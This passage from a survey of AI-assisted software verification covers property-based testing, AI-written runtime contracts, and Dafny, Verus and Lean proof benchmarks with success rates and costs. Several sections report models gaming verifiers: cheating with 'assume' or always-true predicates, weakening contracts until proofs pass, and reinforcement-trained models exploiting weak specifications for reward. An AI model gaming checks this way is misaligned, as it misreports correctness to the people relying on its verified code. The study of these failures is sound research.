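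Later agents have found bugs on a similar scale. *Ephyra* (Keles, 2026) reports 535 previously unknown bugs in 26 systems, found with a property-based testing library that the monitoring company Datadog built for coding agents. The total doesn't show how much the bugs mattered. After filing more than 500 reports in a month, Keles wonders in *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?* (2026) whether cases that billions of people never ran into were important.

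### Whether more formal methods do better

Luu's experiment mainly tested whether telling an agent to use a particular method improves its code. It used 26 versions of the prompt. One gave no instructions about testing, and most of the others named a tool or technique, ranging from Rust's built-in tests and property-based testing to TLA+, Verus and Lean. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the Zstd task 160 times with each version, and half of those attempts used a higher effort setting. Hidden tests graded the programs.

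No named method clearly beat the prompt without instructions, which scored well above average. At the higher effort setting, prompts about fuzzing (feeding a program random inputs, usually to make it crash) and property-based testing did slightly better on average than those about formal methods. Luu warns against reading much into the exact ranking.

The agents mostly used the methods badly. With Verus, they proved facts about abstract arithmetic and left their code unverified. One proof assumed that three numbers were between 0 and a limit, then concluded the same thing with the numbers in a different order. Of the 160 runs with QuickCheck, a property-based testing library, 63 checked only one property. Agents told to use fuzzing mostly sent random bytes, which the program rejected before reaching any difficult code. In ten runs they generated random inputs with a valid structure, and half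 of those runs found real bugs.

Poor inputs also spoiled ordinary tests. Zstd requires a program to read certain bits in the reverse of the order it wrote them, and agents often got this wrong. In one run, the agent identified the order as risky and wrote a test for it, but the test data was the same in both directions, so the broken program passed.

These results come from one model and one task, and they measure the effect of naming a method in a prompt, not what the method can do when used skillfully. Luu's short set of instructions got the highest score. It told agents to list likely mistakes, then find inputs on which each mistake would change the answer. The agents ignored parts of it, so the score only hints that advice about choosing inputs is more useful than the name of a technique.

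Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Logic bugs break the implicit rules of how software should work, and they rarely cause the crashes that automated tools look for. Anthropic compared four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest methods worked best. This is good reason not to assume that a more formal method will find more bugs. The result applies only to finding bugs, and searching cannot establish that a program is free of some kind of bug.

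Simple methods and automated ones can also find different bugs. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools that Google runs on V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. In six months, BigSleep, a system based on language models, found 45 vulnerabilities, and the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37. The overlap was 25% when the reports were compared directly, a method that tends to underestimate it. In separate experiments on older vulnerabilities, it was roughly 60%.

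### Runtime contracts written by AI

A runtime contract can catch a logic bug that doesn't crash the program, as long as the contract includes the rule the bug breaks. Endres and colleagues, who had GPT-4 write the two postconditions for the duplicates task, also tested AI-written postconditions on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects. In results published in 2024, the postconditions caught 64 bugs, about one in eight.

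A postcondition counted as catching a bug only if it failed on the buggy code and held on the fixed code. The second condition removes false alarms, but a developer who still has the bug has no fixed version to compare with, and would have to investigate the false alarms too. The models were from 2023, so current ones would probably catch more.

A class invariant is a contract on an object instead of a single function, and it must hold between calls to the object's methods. For a list that stores its own length, an invariant might be that the stored length equals the number of elements. *Fuzzing Class Specifications* (Molina, d'Amorim and Aguirre, 2022) observes that developers rarely write executable specifications of classes, and that tools which infer them usually support only certain kinds of assertion. The paper's tool generates candidate assertions from a grammar, so a developer can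 add a new kind by changing the grammar. ClassInvGen, a 2025 tool for C++, has a language model write the invariants together with test inputs for checking them. In its developers' experiments, it outperformed both a language model alone and Daikon, an older tool that infers invariants from recorded runs.

*The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* proposes a similar loop for security audits, in which a model writes down the invariants it is assuming and a fuzzer then tries to break them. Suresh, Korczynski and Vanegue (2026) tested such a loop on a large scale in *Agentic Separation Logic Specification Synthesis*. Their system, Spec-Agent, infers preconditions and postconditions for C++ functions, including rules about memory, and writes them in separation logic. In this notation, x ↦ 5 means that memory cell x holds 5, and a star between two statements means that they concern separate parts of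 memory, so x ↦ 5 ★ y ↦ 5 means that x and y are different cells that both hold 5.

Spec-Agent turns each contract into an executable assertion. "For all" becomes a loop over the elements of a container, and the star becomes a check that the two sides touched no common address. A coding agent has already generalised the project's unit tests so that a fuzzer can supply their inputs. If any input violates the assertion, the model receives that input and tries again.

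The table compares Spec-Agent, using the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-Next, with Claude Code, using Opus 4.6, on 1,159 functions from two open-source libraries. A trivial contract is one that reduces to "true".

| Library and system | Passed all fuzzing | Passed and not trivial | Failed | Did not compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDE, Spec-Agent | 86% | 81% | 0% | 14% |
| BDE, Claude Code | 81% | 67% | 5% | 14% |
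| BlazingMQ, Spec-Agent | 78% | 65% | 0% | 22% |
| BlazingMQ, Claude Code | 67% | 59% | 2% | 31% |

Suresh and colleagues give the first column as their main result, but vacuous contracts inflate its figures. When those contracts are excluded, Spec-Agent's lead over Claude Code grows on BDE and shrinks on BlazingMQ. Two experts read 100 contracts from each library and found none that would raise a false alarm.

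Fuzzing can show that a contract is too strict for the current code, but not that it is too weak, because a weak contract passes. It also tests the contract against what the code does now, even if that behaviour is wrong. If a C++ version of `remove_duplicates` kept one copy of each number, an accurate contract for it would pass every fuzz test, even if the developer wanted [1,3,4]. Spec-Agent also gives the model the function's comments, which might reveal the conflict. But if the model then wrote the contract the developer wanted, fuzzing would reject it.

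### Writing a contract before the tests

Contracts can also help an agent that never runs them. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts*, Tufano, McClure and colleagues (2026) had one agent write down in prose what each function requires and guarantees, then write tests from that document. A second agent wrote tests directly. Both used Gemini 3 Flash and worked on code from 90 past bugs in Google's production systems.

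With five runs per bug, the agent that wrote contracts produced tests that detected 63.2% of the bugs, 9.8 percentage points more than the other agent's tests. The difference is narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.035). Branch coverage was also 2.5 percentage points higher.

The tests detected the bug 54.9% of the time when the contract contained the rule that the bug had broken, compared with 19.4% when the rule was missing. Some of this gap may exist because an obvious rule is easier to write down and to test. Even with the right rule in the contract, the tests missed the bug almost half the time, since the agent also had to find an input that triggered it.

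The bug-detection figures measure how well the tests would protect correct code if somebody reintroduced the bug, not whether the agents found bugs in the code they were given. Both agents saw only the fixed code, and the researchers then ran the tests on the older, buggy version to see whether any failed. An agent that started from the buggy code could have taken the bug for intended behaviour and written it into the contract. The paper's formula counts a bug as detected if any test fails on the buggy version, even if the test itself is wrong. The figures therefore depend on a separate check, in which Tufano and colleagues recorded whether each set of tests passed on the fixed code.

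### Running costs

Type checking usually takes seconds, so it is the quickest of these checks for what it covers, but it covers only what the types express.

A property-based test of `remove_duplicates` also takes well under a second, because Hypothesis tries only 100 inputs by default. By the earlier arithmetic for random tests, a fault that affects less than about 3% of the generated inputs has more than a 5% chance of going undetected. Trying 3,000 inputs lowers that threshold to about 0.1%. This still takes only seconds for a function this small, but it could take hours for a test that has to start a database each time.

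Runtime contracts add running time to every call. At ten nanoseconds per comparison, the contract for the duplicates task takes about a second to check a list of 10,000 numbers, while a program with a hash table does the task itself in about a millisecond. The contract could use a hash table too, but it would then resemble the code it checks and could contain the same mistakes. When Luu told agents to compare two implementations, they wrote the same thing twice, with the same bug in both.

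Having an agent write the checks costs far more than running them. Maaz and colleagues' agent took an average of 8.8 minutes and $5.87 per module, or $5.56 per bug report. They calculated a cost of $9.93 per valid bug, and the same calculation gives about $17 per bug worth reporting. More instructions can raise the cost without improving the code. When Luu's agents had the official instructions for Hegel, another property-based testing library, their runs cost 26% more at medium effort and 41% more at the higher setting, but their programs were not correct more often.

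Paying people to sort real bugs from false alarms is probably the largest expense. In a later phase of their project, Maaz and colleagues sent the most serious reports to three expert reviewers, who spent an average of an hour on each bug. The team dropped any report that one of the three was unsure about, then checked the rest themselves before filing anything. At any professional wage, an hour of review costs several times as much as the $5.56 it cost to produce the report with the agent.

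## Benchmarks of proving code against a given specification

Proofs close the gaps that tests and runtime contracts leave, but until recently writing one took an expert. In the benchmarks below, each task comes with a formal specification, and an AI model has to write the proof. Often it has to write the code as well, which is called vericoding. The benchmarks measure how often models meet a specification, but not whether it is the right one.

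### The prove-and-repair loop

In nearly all the systems, a model writes a program and a proof, a verifier lists what it could not prove, and the model edits the file and tries again until everything passes or the budget runs out.

Suppose a model has to meet the first clause of the Dafny contract for `RemoveDuplicates`. Its first draft has a correct loop but no invariants, so Dafny reports that it can't prove the postcondition. The model adds the invariant that r holds exactly those numbers among the first k that occur once in the whole list. Dafny then reports that a pass through the loop might not preserve this invariant. The code is right, but the solver hasn't derived that the first k + 1 elements are the first k followed by `s[k]`, so the model adds an assertion saying so. Dafny may still fail to prove the postcondition until the model asserts, after the loop, that the first k elements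 are the whole list.

*DafnyPro* (2026) gives a real example of that last failure, in a method to check whether a key occurs exactly once in an array. The failed attempt had a sensible invariant about the number of occurrences so far but lacked the line `assert a[..] == a[..a.Length]`. The version that verifies includes this line, which only restates that the first `a.Length` elements are the whole array.

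The loop also needs protection against cheating. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a program first checks that every original `requires` and `ensures` clause is still in the file and rejects constructs such as `assume`, which make Dafny accept a claim without proof. Dafny then runs, and a second model checks for subtler tricks, such as redefining a predicate so that it is always true. For the next attempt, the first model gets its previous file with the errors, plus a running summary of lessons from earlier attempts.

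The feedback makes a large difference. GPT-5.5 restored the missing proof hints in 55% of a set of Dafny programs on the first attempt, and in 89% when AxDafny gave it up to 20 attempts. Most of the gain came in the first five attempts. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) tested five models on proving that pairs of programs behave the same. Feedback from a checker raised the share of accepted proofs from 56% to 80%, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 exceeded 97%. The models were less reliable as their own checkers, accepting 27 of 411 claims that a solver had refuted.

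### The vericoding benchmark

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) presents the largest benchmark of this kind, with 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. Each of the nine models tested had five attempts per task, or ten for a small set of tasks on large-integer arithmetic. Counting a task as solved if any model succeeded, the models together solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model in Dafny, Claude Opus 4.1, solved 67.5%. GPT-5 was the best in the other two languages, solving 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean.

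Adding the English description to the prompt made no significant difference on the tasks taken from VERINA, though scores were slightly lower on average. This is plausible for small functions whose specification already contains everything the description could add, but the result may not hold for larger programs.

The three rates come from different tasks, so they can't be read as a ranking of the languages. About a quarter of the Lean tasks counted in the 27% use a notation for Hoare triples that was new to Lean, and the nine models together solved only 7.6% of those. Without them, the Lean rate would be about 33%. For the HumanEval exercises, the Lean specifications came from CLEVER, a separate Lean benchmark, while a model translated the Dafny ones from Python. The combined success rates on these exercises were 93% in Dafny and 8% in Lean, but nobody can tell how much of the gap comes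 from the language and how much from the specifications.

Translation also changed the difficulty of some tasks. In a small sample of successful solutions, Bursuc and colleagues judged that about 9% had overly weak specifications and another 15% had poor translations. A Verus proof also often establishes more than a Dafny proof of the same statement, because Rust's integers can overflow, while Dafny's have no upper limit.

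The paper's claim of rapid progress also relies on a figure that combines all the models. *DafnyBench* (2024) is a collection of existing Dafny programs with the invariants and assertions removed. The code and specification are given, so a model only has to restore enough hints for the proof to succeed. The best result rose from 68% with Claude 3 Opus in June 2024 to 96% for all the models combined in 2025. The best single model, Opus 4.1, reached 89%.

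### AlgoVeri and its identical contracts

In *AlgoVeri*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the differences between tasks by giving each of 77 textbook algorithms, from heaps and sorting to red-black trees and maximum flow, preconditions and postconditions with the same meaning in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Experts wrote and compared the specifications by hand. For some of the hardest tasks, the researchers also proved in Lean that every clause could be satisfied and that dropping any clause would allow unintended behaviour.

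In the table, the main figure is the share of tasks solved. The figure in brackets also counts files that the verifier accepted but a language-model judge rejected.

| Model and budget | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, 15 repair rounds | 40% (56%) | 25% (26%) | 8% (9%) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 repair rounds | 43% (49%) | 12% (14%) | 12% (23%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, ten runs of 15 rounds | 29% (44%) | 10% (13%) | 14% (26%) |

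The judge rejected solutions that cheated, for example by assuming a contradiction. The judge also rejected solutions that implemented a simpler algorithm than the task asked for, such as a union-find structure (which tracks how items are grouped) without the step that makes it fast. A simpler algorithm satisfies the contract because the contract doesn't specify speed.

Every model tested did best in Dafny. The order of Verus and Lean is much less certain. Gemini did three times as well in Verus as in Lean, Codex did equally well in both, and the open-weight GPT-OSS did better in Lean. With 77 tasks, a gap of four percentage points is only three tasks. The common definitions may also put Lean at a disadvantage, since Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a Lean user would sometimes write them differently.

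Repair helped Gemini, the stronger model, more than GPT-OSS. Gemini's success rate in Dafny nearly tripled over the 15 rounds, while GPT-OSS stopped improving after about three rounds. For GPT-OSS, starting over worked as well as repairing a failed attempt, given the same total amount of generated text.

Almost every model failed on algorithms whose correctness depends on a property of the whole data structure. In a red-black tree, a kind of balanced search tree, for example, it is fairly easy to prove that one rotation keeps neighbouring elements in order. Proving insertion correct is harder, because the proof must show that every path from the root to a leaf still contains the same number of black nodes.

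### What a solver saves and when it times out

An SMT solver fills in steps that would have to be written out in a proof assistant, but models often fail to predict which ones. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) shows a Verus proof in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 16 lines of argument, including a proof by contradiction, although the solver could derive the result from one library lemma. On the tasks it solved, Sonnet added a median of 24 lines of proof, compared with 9 for the human experts.

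The solver can also time out on a correct proof because it has too many facts to work with. In a large method, these facts include the contract, all the invariants and every definition they use. Each value the solver tries in a "for all" statement may create new expressions that lead it to try more values.

In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) measured this problem while using Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 to verify 37 difficult algorithms. In the Lengauer–Tarjan graph algorithm, the main method still had 36 timeouts after the agent hid some definitions from the solver. The agent then hid all of them and proved each needed fact in a small lemma that revealed only the definitions it used. The timeouts disappeared, and the solver's work fell from 2,098 million units to 144 million.

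Other remedies are less predictable. Checking each assertion separately cut the work for one algorithm from 113 million units to 5 million, but ran out of memory on the main method of another. In seven cases where every other technique had failed, testing on random inputs showed that the statement to be proved was false.

These 37 verifications include the kind of graph algorithms that the models failed on in AlgoVeri nine months earlier. But people approved the contracts and sometimes redirected the agent when it got stuck, so the two results don't measure the same thing.

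Lean's feedback is more specific. Suppose a model is proving the second half of the Lean theorem about `removeDuplicates`, that a number is in the result exactly when it occurs once in the input. After the model unfolds the definition and simplifies, Lean can display what is left to prove:

```lean
s.count x = 1 → x ∈ s
```

The missing fact is that a number that occurs once in a list is in the list. When an invariant fails, Dafny reports its location and sometimes a counterexample, but usually not the missing step.

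The model still has to find or prove that fact, and Lean's mathematical library contains hundreds of thousands of lemmas, compared with hundreds in Verus's standard library. In AlgoVeri, Gemini often cited Lean lemmas that don't exist. In Verus, which combines Rust's rules with its own, Gemini kept making syntax and type errors through all 15 rounds. In Dafny, it fixed such errors within a few rounds and spent the rest on the logic.

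Lean also requires less trust than Dafny, because a small kernel checks Lean proofs, while Dafny proofs depend on a large solver in which researchers have found bugs. A developer who can accept that risk has much less to write with Dafny, because of the solver.

### What newer agents reach

Restoring hints to programs the size of those in DafnyBench is now largely a solved task. By June 2026, AxDafny with Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved 92.7% of the benchmark within 20 attempts per program. That is less than 4 points above the 89% that Opus 4.1 had already reached in the vericoding paper. Breen and colleagues report a 6.5-point improvement because they treat DafnyPro's 86.2% as the best earlier result.

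Writing both the program and its proof is harder than writing the proof alone. On 250 competition problems translated into Dafny, AxDafny solved 56.4%, while GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% in a single attempt. AxDafny solved 75% of the easy problems and 28% of the hard ones.

Breen and colleagues then compiled the verified solutions to Python and ran them on the original competition's tests. Of 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems, only 38 passed. Another 83 ran out of time and 6 ran out of memory, but none gave a wrong answer. Dafny's translation to Python accounts for some of the slowness, but the main reason is that the specifications set no limit on running time, and a slow, simple program is easier to prove correct. The contract for `RemoveDuplicates` also sets no limit, so it accepts a program that rescans the whole list for every element.

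Changing how models worked with Lean raised scores more than switching to newer models did. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, reran 423 of the vericoding benchmark's Lean tasks in May 2026. With the original method and reasoning turned off, newer closed models from US companies scored about the same as their predecessors. When the models could search Lean's library and decide when to run the checker, scores rose sharply, and GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks within 50 model calls each.

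Yao also tried tree search, in which a coordinating agent starts several approaches and decides which to continue. The better version solved more medium-difficulty tasks than a single uninterrupted agent and used fewer tokens, but the single agent did better on the hardest tasks.

In the 2025 vericoding experiments, the nine models together solved only 25% of VERINA's tasks in Lean and 8% of CLEVER's. The best individual scores were 15% and 4%, respectively. By the end of that year, Harmonic reported that its prover Aristotle had solved 96.8% of VERINA's proof-generation tasks. That test covers only the proofs, so part of the increase is due to an easier task.

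Training a model against the verifier can also help, but it rewards the model for exploiting weak specifications. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained open models on Dafny tasks and rewarded them when the verifier accepted their work. The success rate rose from 2% to 58%, largely because the models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the problems. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks, training over several rounds of feedback raised the rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

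Tan's thesis also includes a method for Lean that splits a proof into smaller goals. On VERINA, it solved 7 of 42 tasks that had remained unsolved.

### Real systems and the lemmas that people wrote

The programs in these benchmarks are short. For VeruSAGE-Bench, Yang and colleagues took 849 proof tasks from eight Rust systems that experts had already verified with Verus, including an operating system, a memory allocator and a storage system. A task comes with 498 lines of specification on average. The code is fixed, and the model must write the proof.

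Claude Opus 4.5 proved 94% of the tasks, at an average of $13.65 and 15 minutes each. Memorisation probably doesn't explain this result, because one of the systems wasn't public when the models were trained, and Opus proved 93% of the tasks from it. First attempts rarely succeeded. For example, Sonnet 4.5 got only 3% of the tasks right before seeing any feedback, though it eventually proved 81%.

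These scores depend partly on human work that remains in the files. For 460 of the tasks, the experts had split the proof into lemmas, and the benchmark removes the lemmas' proofs but keeps their statements. When the researchers removed the statements too, Opus's success rate on these tasks fell only from 92% to 87%, but the average cost rose to $52. On the hardest project, a controller for the cluster-management system Kubernetes, Opus proved 41% of the tasks at $96 per task. In one case it spent more than $500 and stopped without finding a proof.

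Many of that project's proofs need an inductive invariant, like the one that ruled out negative stock in the shop example, and nothing in the task shows what the invariant should be.

*SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) removes the lemmas gradually. One of its tasks is a function that checks whether a list is in ascending order with no value occurring more than twice. The code is simple, but the human proof uses 17 lemmas. One of them is that a value's count in two joined lists equals the sum of its counts in each list. The agent has to prove one lemma at the first of 24 levels and is given no lemmas at the last.

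In November 2026, GPT-6 Sol solved the last level for 52 of 60 sampled targets, with a limit of $5 per attempt, but it could reliably solve only 35% of all the levels. The second figure is lower because a few targets have very long proofs, including one that accounts for 894 of the sample's 2,784 levels. The eight targets that Sol failed to solve must contain at least 65% of the levels. The agent no longer needs the experts' lemmas for typical functions in these projects, but it still needs them for the few results that depend on hundreds of others. Sol's successful proofs rarely recreated the missing lemmas and usually split the problem differently.

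Scores on real Lean projects have also risen quickly. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) contains 500 theorems from open-source verification projects, each with its surrounding code and definitions. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) tested agents on 100 of them, with up to eight attempts per theorem and three compiler runs per attempt. Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 in Claude Code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93 in Codex and, at the same effort setting, 67 in another coding agent, OpenCode. GPT-5.6 Sol also solved all 100 in Codex with Lwin's tools added.

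Some of these proofs rely on unproved lemmas in the project, or on other assumptions that a stricter audit would reject. Under the stricter audit, Opus 5 solved 89. The other 400 theorems may also be harder.

The table gives the average cost of each solved task, including money spent on failures.

| Source, model and tasks | Solved | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, GPT-5 with a specialised agent, 849 Verus tasks | 56% | about $0.90 |
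| Yang and colleagues, Opus 4.5, the same tasks | 94% | about $15 |
| Yang and colleagues, Opus 4.5, 460 tasks without lemmas | 87% | about $60 |
| Yang and colleagues, Opus 4.5, hardest project without lemmas | 41% | about $230 |
| Lwin, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 100 Lean tasks | 93% | about $0.75 |
| Lwin, GPT-5.6 Sol with Lwin's tools, the same tasks | 100% | about $0.60 |
| Lwin, Opus 5 in Claude Code, the same tasks | 100% | about $1.35 |

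The Lean and Verus tasks differ too much for the table to show which language is cheaper. Opus 5 read about 540,000 tokens per solved Lean task and wrote about 21,000, so most of the tokens were context that the agent reread. In VeruSAGE-Bench, the cost per solved task varies by a factor of about 250, depending on the model, the project and whether someone has already worked out the lemmas.

### Programs whose parts must fit together

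When Dafny or Verus checks a function that calls another, it normally uses only the called function's contract, not its code. Suppose a new function relies on `RemoveDuplicates` to keep the numbers in order. If the contract contains only the clause about which numbers remain, the new function's proof fails even though the program works. Someone has to add the order clause and prove that `RemoveDuplicates` satisfies it.

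The vericoding benchmark includes about 4,000 Lean tasks with several functions each, which Bursuc and colleagues reported separately from their main results. One task is to implement a heap's insert and remove operations and prove that removing every element produces a sorted list. At least one model solved 42% of these tasks, but their specifications are weaker and allow more trivial solutions.

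*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test, with 43 Lean repositories adapted from real projects. Across these repositories, an agent has to write 743 functions and prove 2,705 specifications about them, and a repository counts as solved only if every proof passes. With 90 minutes per repository, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting solved 27 of the 43. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 8 and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 2, though both were often still writing proofs when time ran out.

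GPT-5.5 proved 87% of the individual specifications. Its failures were concentrated in particular repositories, where many specifications depended on the same few invariants. An agent that missed those invariants couldn't fix the problem by retrying one proof at a time. If the failures had been spread at random, an average repository, with 63 specifications, would have had about one chance in 5,000 of passing completely.

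By contrast, 80 of the 82 complete solutions, across all models and both versions of the benchmark, had at least one lemma that supported two or more specifications. In the other runs, the success rate on specifications also fell from 84% where the reference solution used no helper lemma to 51% where it used a chain of four or more.

The agents usually settled on their code in the first half of a run and then worked only on the proofs, though changing the code can work better. In five cases, an agent replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler one and proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when it had to use the original code. As with the competition problems, the simpler programs were correct but less efficient.

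In May 2026, Tan's attempt at repository-scale work gave weak results on a Lean benchmark built from a cryptography library. Lwin describes a much larger Lean development that GPT-6 Astra had completed by October. The model proved, among other things, that every computation in a small dependently typed language terminates. The proof runs to about 28,600 lines in 233 files. An operator gave strategic guidance and helped the run recover from technical failures, so the result doesn't show what the model could have done alone.

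## Audits of specifications written by AI

Outside benchmarks, developers rarely have a formal specification to give the agent, so it works from a prompt and writes the contract along with the code and the proof. A successful proof then shows only that the code satisfies the contract, and an agent that keeps editing until the verifier accepts its work can succeed by weakening the contract. *ATLAS* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a system that turns contest problems into verified Dafny programs. The postconditions the system wrote were often too weak to begin with, and successive rounds of error correction weakened them further.

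### A contract that accepts the empty list

Suppose a developer asks for the elements that two lists have in common, and the agent writes this:

```dafny
method CommonElements(a: seq<int>, b: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall x :: x in r ==> x in a && x in b
{
  r := [];
}
```

The postcondition requires every number in the result to occur in both lists. An empty result contains no number that could break this rule, so Dafny accepts a program that always returns an empty result. The mistake is the arrow `==>`, which expresses an implication in only one direction. If it pointed the other way, every common number would have to be in the result, but a program could satisfy the contract by returning all of `a`. The equivalence sign `<==>` requires both conditions.

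For the lists [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], the three versions give these verdicts:

| Result | With `==>` | With the arrow reversed | With `<==>` |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2,3] | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| [] | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| [1,2,3] | rejected | accepted | rejected |
| [3,2,2] | accepted | accepted | accepted |

The last row may or may not be a fault, since the request mentioned neither order nor repeats.

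### Four ways to test a contract

A verifier can check a contract for vacuity, as Certora's does, without any information about what the program is for. This catches only the extreme case. The `==>` contract would pass the check because it rejects [1,2,3] and so isn't vacuous.

Testing the contract on input-output pairs, some of them with altered outputs as in Lahiri's 2024 paper, catches more. Bakšys and colleagues turn each pair into a small lemma, which for the example would look like this:

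```dafny
lemma AcceptsEmptyList(a: seq<int>, b: seq<int>, r: seq<int>)
  requires a == [1, 2, 3] && b == [2, 3, 4]
  requires r == []      // altered output
  ensures forall x :: x in r ==> x in a && x in b
{ }
```

If Dafny proves the lemma, the contract accepts a wrong answer. The choice of alteration matters, because a tester who only added numbers to the correct output would never try the empty list. For a stricter lemma, Dafny must derive a contradiction from the assumption that some result other than [2,3] satisfies the contract. A proof would rule out every wrong output for that input, but Bakšys and colleagues found that such proofs were often too hard for the solver.

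Both methods need care when a task has several right answers. If order doesn't matter, for example, changing [2,3] to [3,2] gives another correct output. The VeriContest benchmark includes 61 extra problems whose answers can only be judged by a program written for each problem. These problems have no test suites, according to *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), and the main evaluation leaves them out.

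Preconditions need their own tests. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows why with the task of returning an integer y greater than x. The postcondition `y > x` passed every test on right and wrong outputs, and it still passed when combined with the precondition `False`. No input satisfies that precondition, so the contract is vacuous, yet a score based only on outputs would rate it as perfect.

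If somebody has already written a reference contract, a verifier can compare the two for all inputs at once. VerusEval, the evaluation framework by Wang and colleagues, uses four implications, where P and Q are the precondition and postcondition from the AI and P₀ and Q₀ are those of the reference:

| Implication | What a proof of it establishes about the AI's contract |
|---|---|
| P₀ ⇒ P | It admits every input that the reference admits |
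| Q ⇒ Q₀ | It accepts only outputs that the reference accepts |
| P ⇒ P₀ | It admits only inputs that the reference admits |
| Q₀ ⇒ Q | It accepts every output that the reference accepts |

Proving the first two implications shows that the contract is at least as strong as the reference, and proving the last two shows that it is no stronger. When the `<==>` version is the reference, the `==>` contract fails only Q ⇒ Q₀, and the empty list is the counterexample.

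Two specifications can be equivalent even when an automatic search fails to prove it. One of Nair and colleagues' tasks is to remove duplicates from a list and sort what is left. The reference specification requires the output to be a rearrangement of the list without its duplicates, in ascending order. GPT-5.6 Sol's specification requires the same members as the input, no repeats and strictly ascending order. Both describe the same output, but the search found no proof that they are equivalent. On VERINA's 189 tasks, the search proved equivalence for at most about 2% of specifications.

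Running the postcondition avoids this problem, because a program that finishes gives a definite answer. A tool must first translate the logic into ordinary code, as Spec-Agent does for C++, but some conditions have no executable form. Post2Exe, the translator that Xie and colleagues built for VeriContest, handles 85% of the benchmark's postconditions, and people review the rest by hand.

Xie and colleagues also used the tool to test the benchmark's own specifications on altered outputs. They found 60 weak postconditions, about 6% of the total, even though experts had already reviewed the specifications. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted array, or -1 for both if the number is absent. The contract accepted [-9,-8] because it did not rule out negative numbers other than -1.

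### Verified programs without a postcondition

A verifier can accept most programs even if few of them include a contract. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published pipeline in which a model writes Dafny and a compiler turns it into Python. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the model, Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 attempts at the HumanEval exercises. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved some useful facts about them, such as that they terminate, but not that they return the right answer. Another 3.4% had a postcondition that used nothing from the separate specification file, and only 1.9% had one tied to that file.

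On two harder sets of problems, Dafny accepted 97.2% and 92.2% of attempts. About a tenth of the accepted programs now had a postcondition, but the share tied to the specification stayed between 2% and 3%.

Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge that the test behind the 1.9% figure is crude. It checks only for the name of a predicate or function from the specification file, so a meaningful postcondition written directly in the method fails, while one that refers to a predicate defined as `true` passes. The 94.7% figure doesn't have this weakness, since a missing postcondition can't be meaningful.

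The prompt format may explain most of the gap. The original pipeline shows the model an example method with no postcondition, followed by tests written as `expect` statements. Dafny assumes the `expect` conditions are true during verification and checks them only when the program runs. The model copied that pattern. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how models behave when told to write contracts, but it shows that a reader can't tell from an acceptance rate whether there was anything to verify.

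Vempaty and colleagues' own, stricter pipeline rejects any component without a tied postcondition and produces Rust programs in which every component has a Dafny proof. Even so, 11.5% of the 1,080 fully verified programs for a Rust version of MBPP, a set of basic exercises, failed hidden tests, as did 14.8% of the 1,545 for VeriContest's LeetCode problems.

A weak contract is only one possible cause. The translation from Dafny to Rust or the test software could be faulty, or the program could be too slow. Slowness is a serious possibility, since it caused most of the test failures among AxDafny's verified programs.

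Vempaty and colleagues also checked the contracts more directly. They took the 1,316 LeetCode programs that had complete proofs and passed the hidden tests, compared the programs' preconditions with the references, and ran their postconditions through Post2Exe. Only 535 programs (41%) passed. Some of the others may have failed only because nobody could prove their preconditions equivalent to the references. Still, correct programs with complete proofs often had contracts that need checking before reuse.

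### How many accepted contracts are wrong

Wang and colleagues applied several tests to the same contracts. They ran four systems with five language models on 762 Rust tasks and collected 13,716 files, each with code, a contract and a proof. Verus accepted 7,134 files, and they could score 7,081 of these. Only 42.3% of the scored files passed the vacuity check, the test on input-output pairs and the comparison with a reference.

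The vacuity check flagged just 104 contracts. On the input-output pairs, 23.6% failed, and the comparison flagged nearly all of those plus many more. But a flag from the comparison means only that a proof failed. By Wang and colleagues' counts, about 24% of the accepted contracts had a counterexample or a proof of vacuity. For another 29%, the only evidence of a fault was a failed proof of implication. The true share of faulty contracts is therefore probably between a quarter and a half, if the references are right.

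The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, are well behind current ones, so these rates are probably too pessimistic now. The warning against ranking systems by the share of their files that the verifier accepts should hold for longer. When two systems used the same model, the verifier accepted 20.6 percentage points more of one system's files than the other's, but the shares of their contracts that were equivalent to the reference differed by at most half a point.

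Of the contracts that passed every input-output pair, Wang and colleagues could prove only 63.2% equivalent to their references. To find out what the pairs miss, they altered contracts known to be equivalent to produce 943 new versions, making each version stricter or looser in one known way. Checking against the pairs detected 81.8% of the changes.

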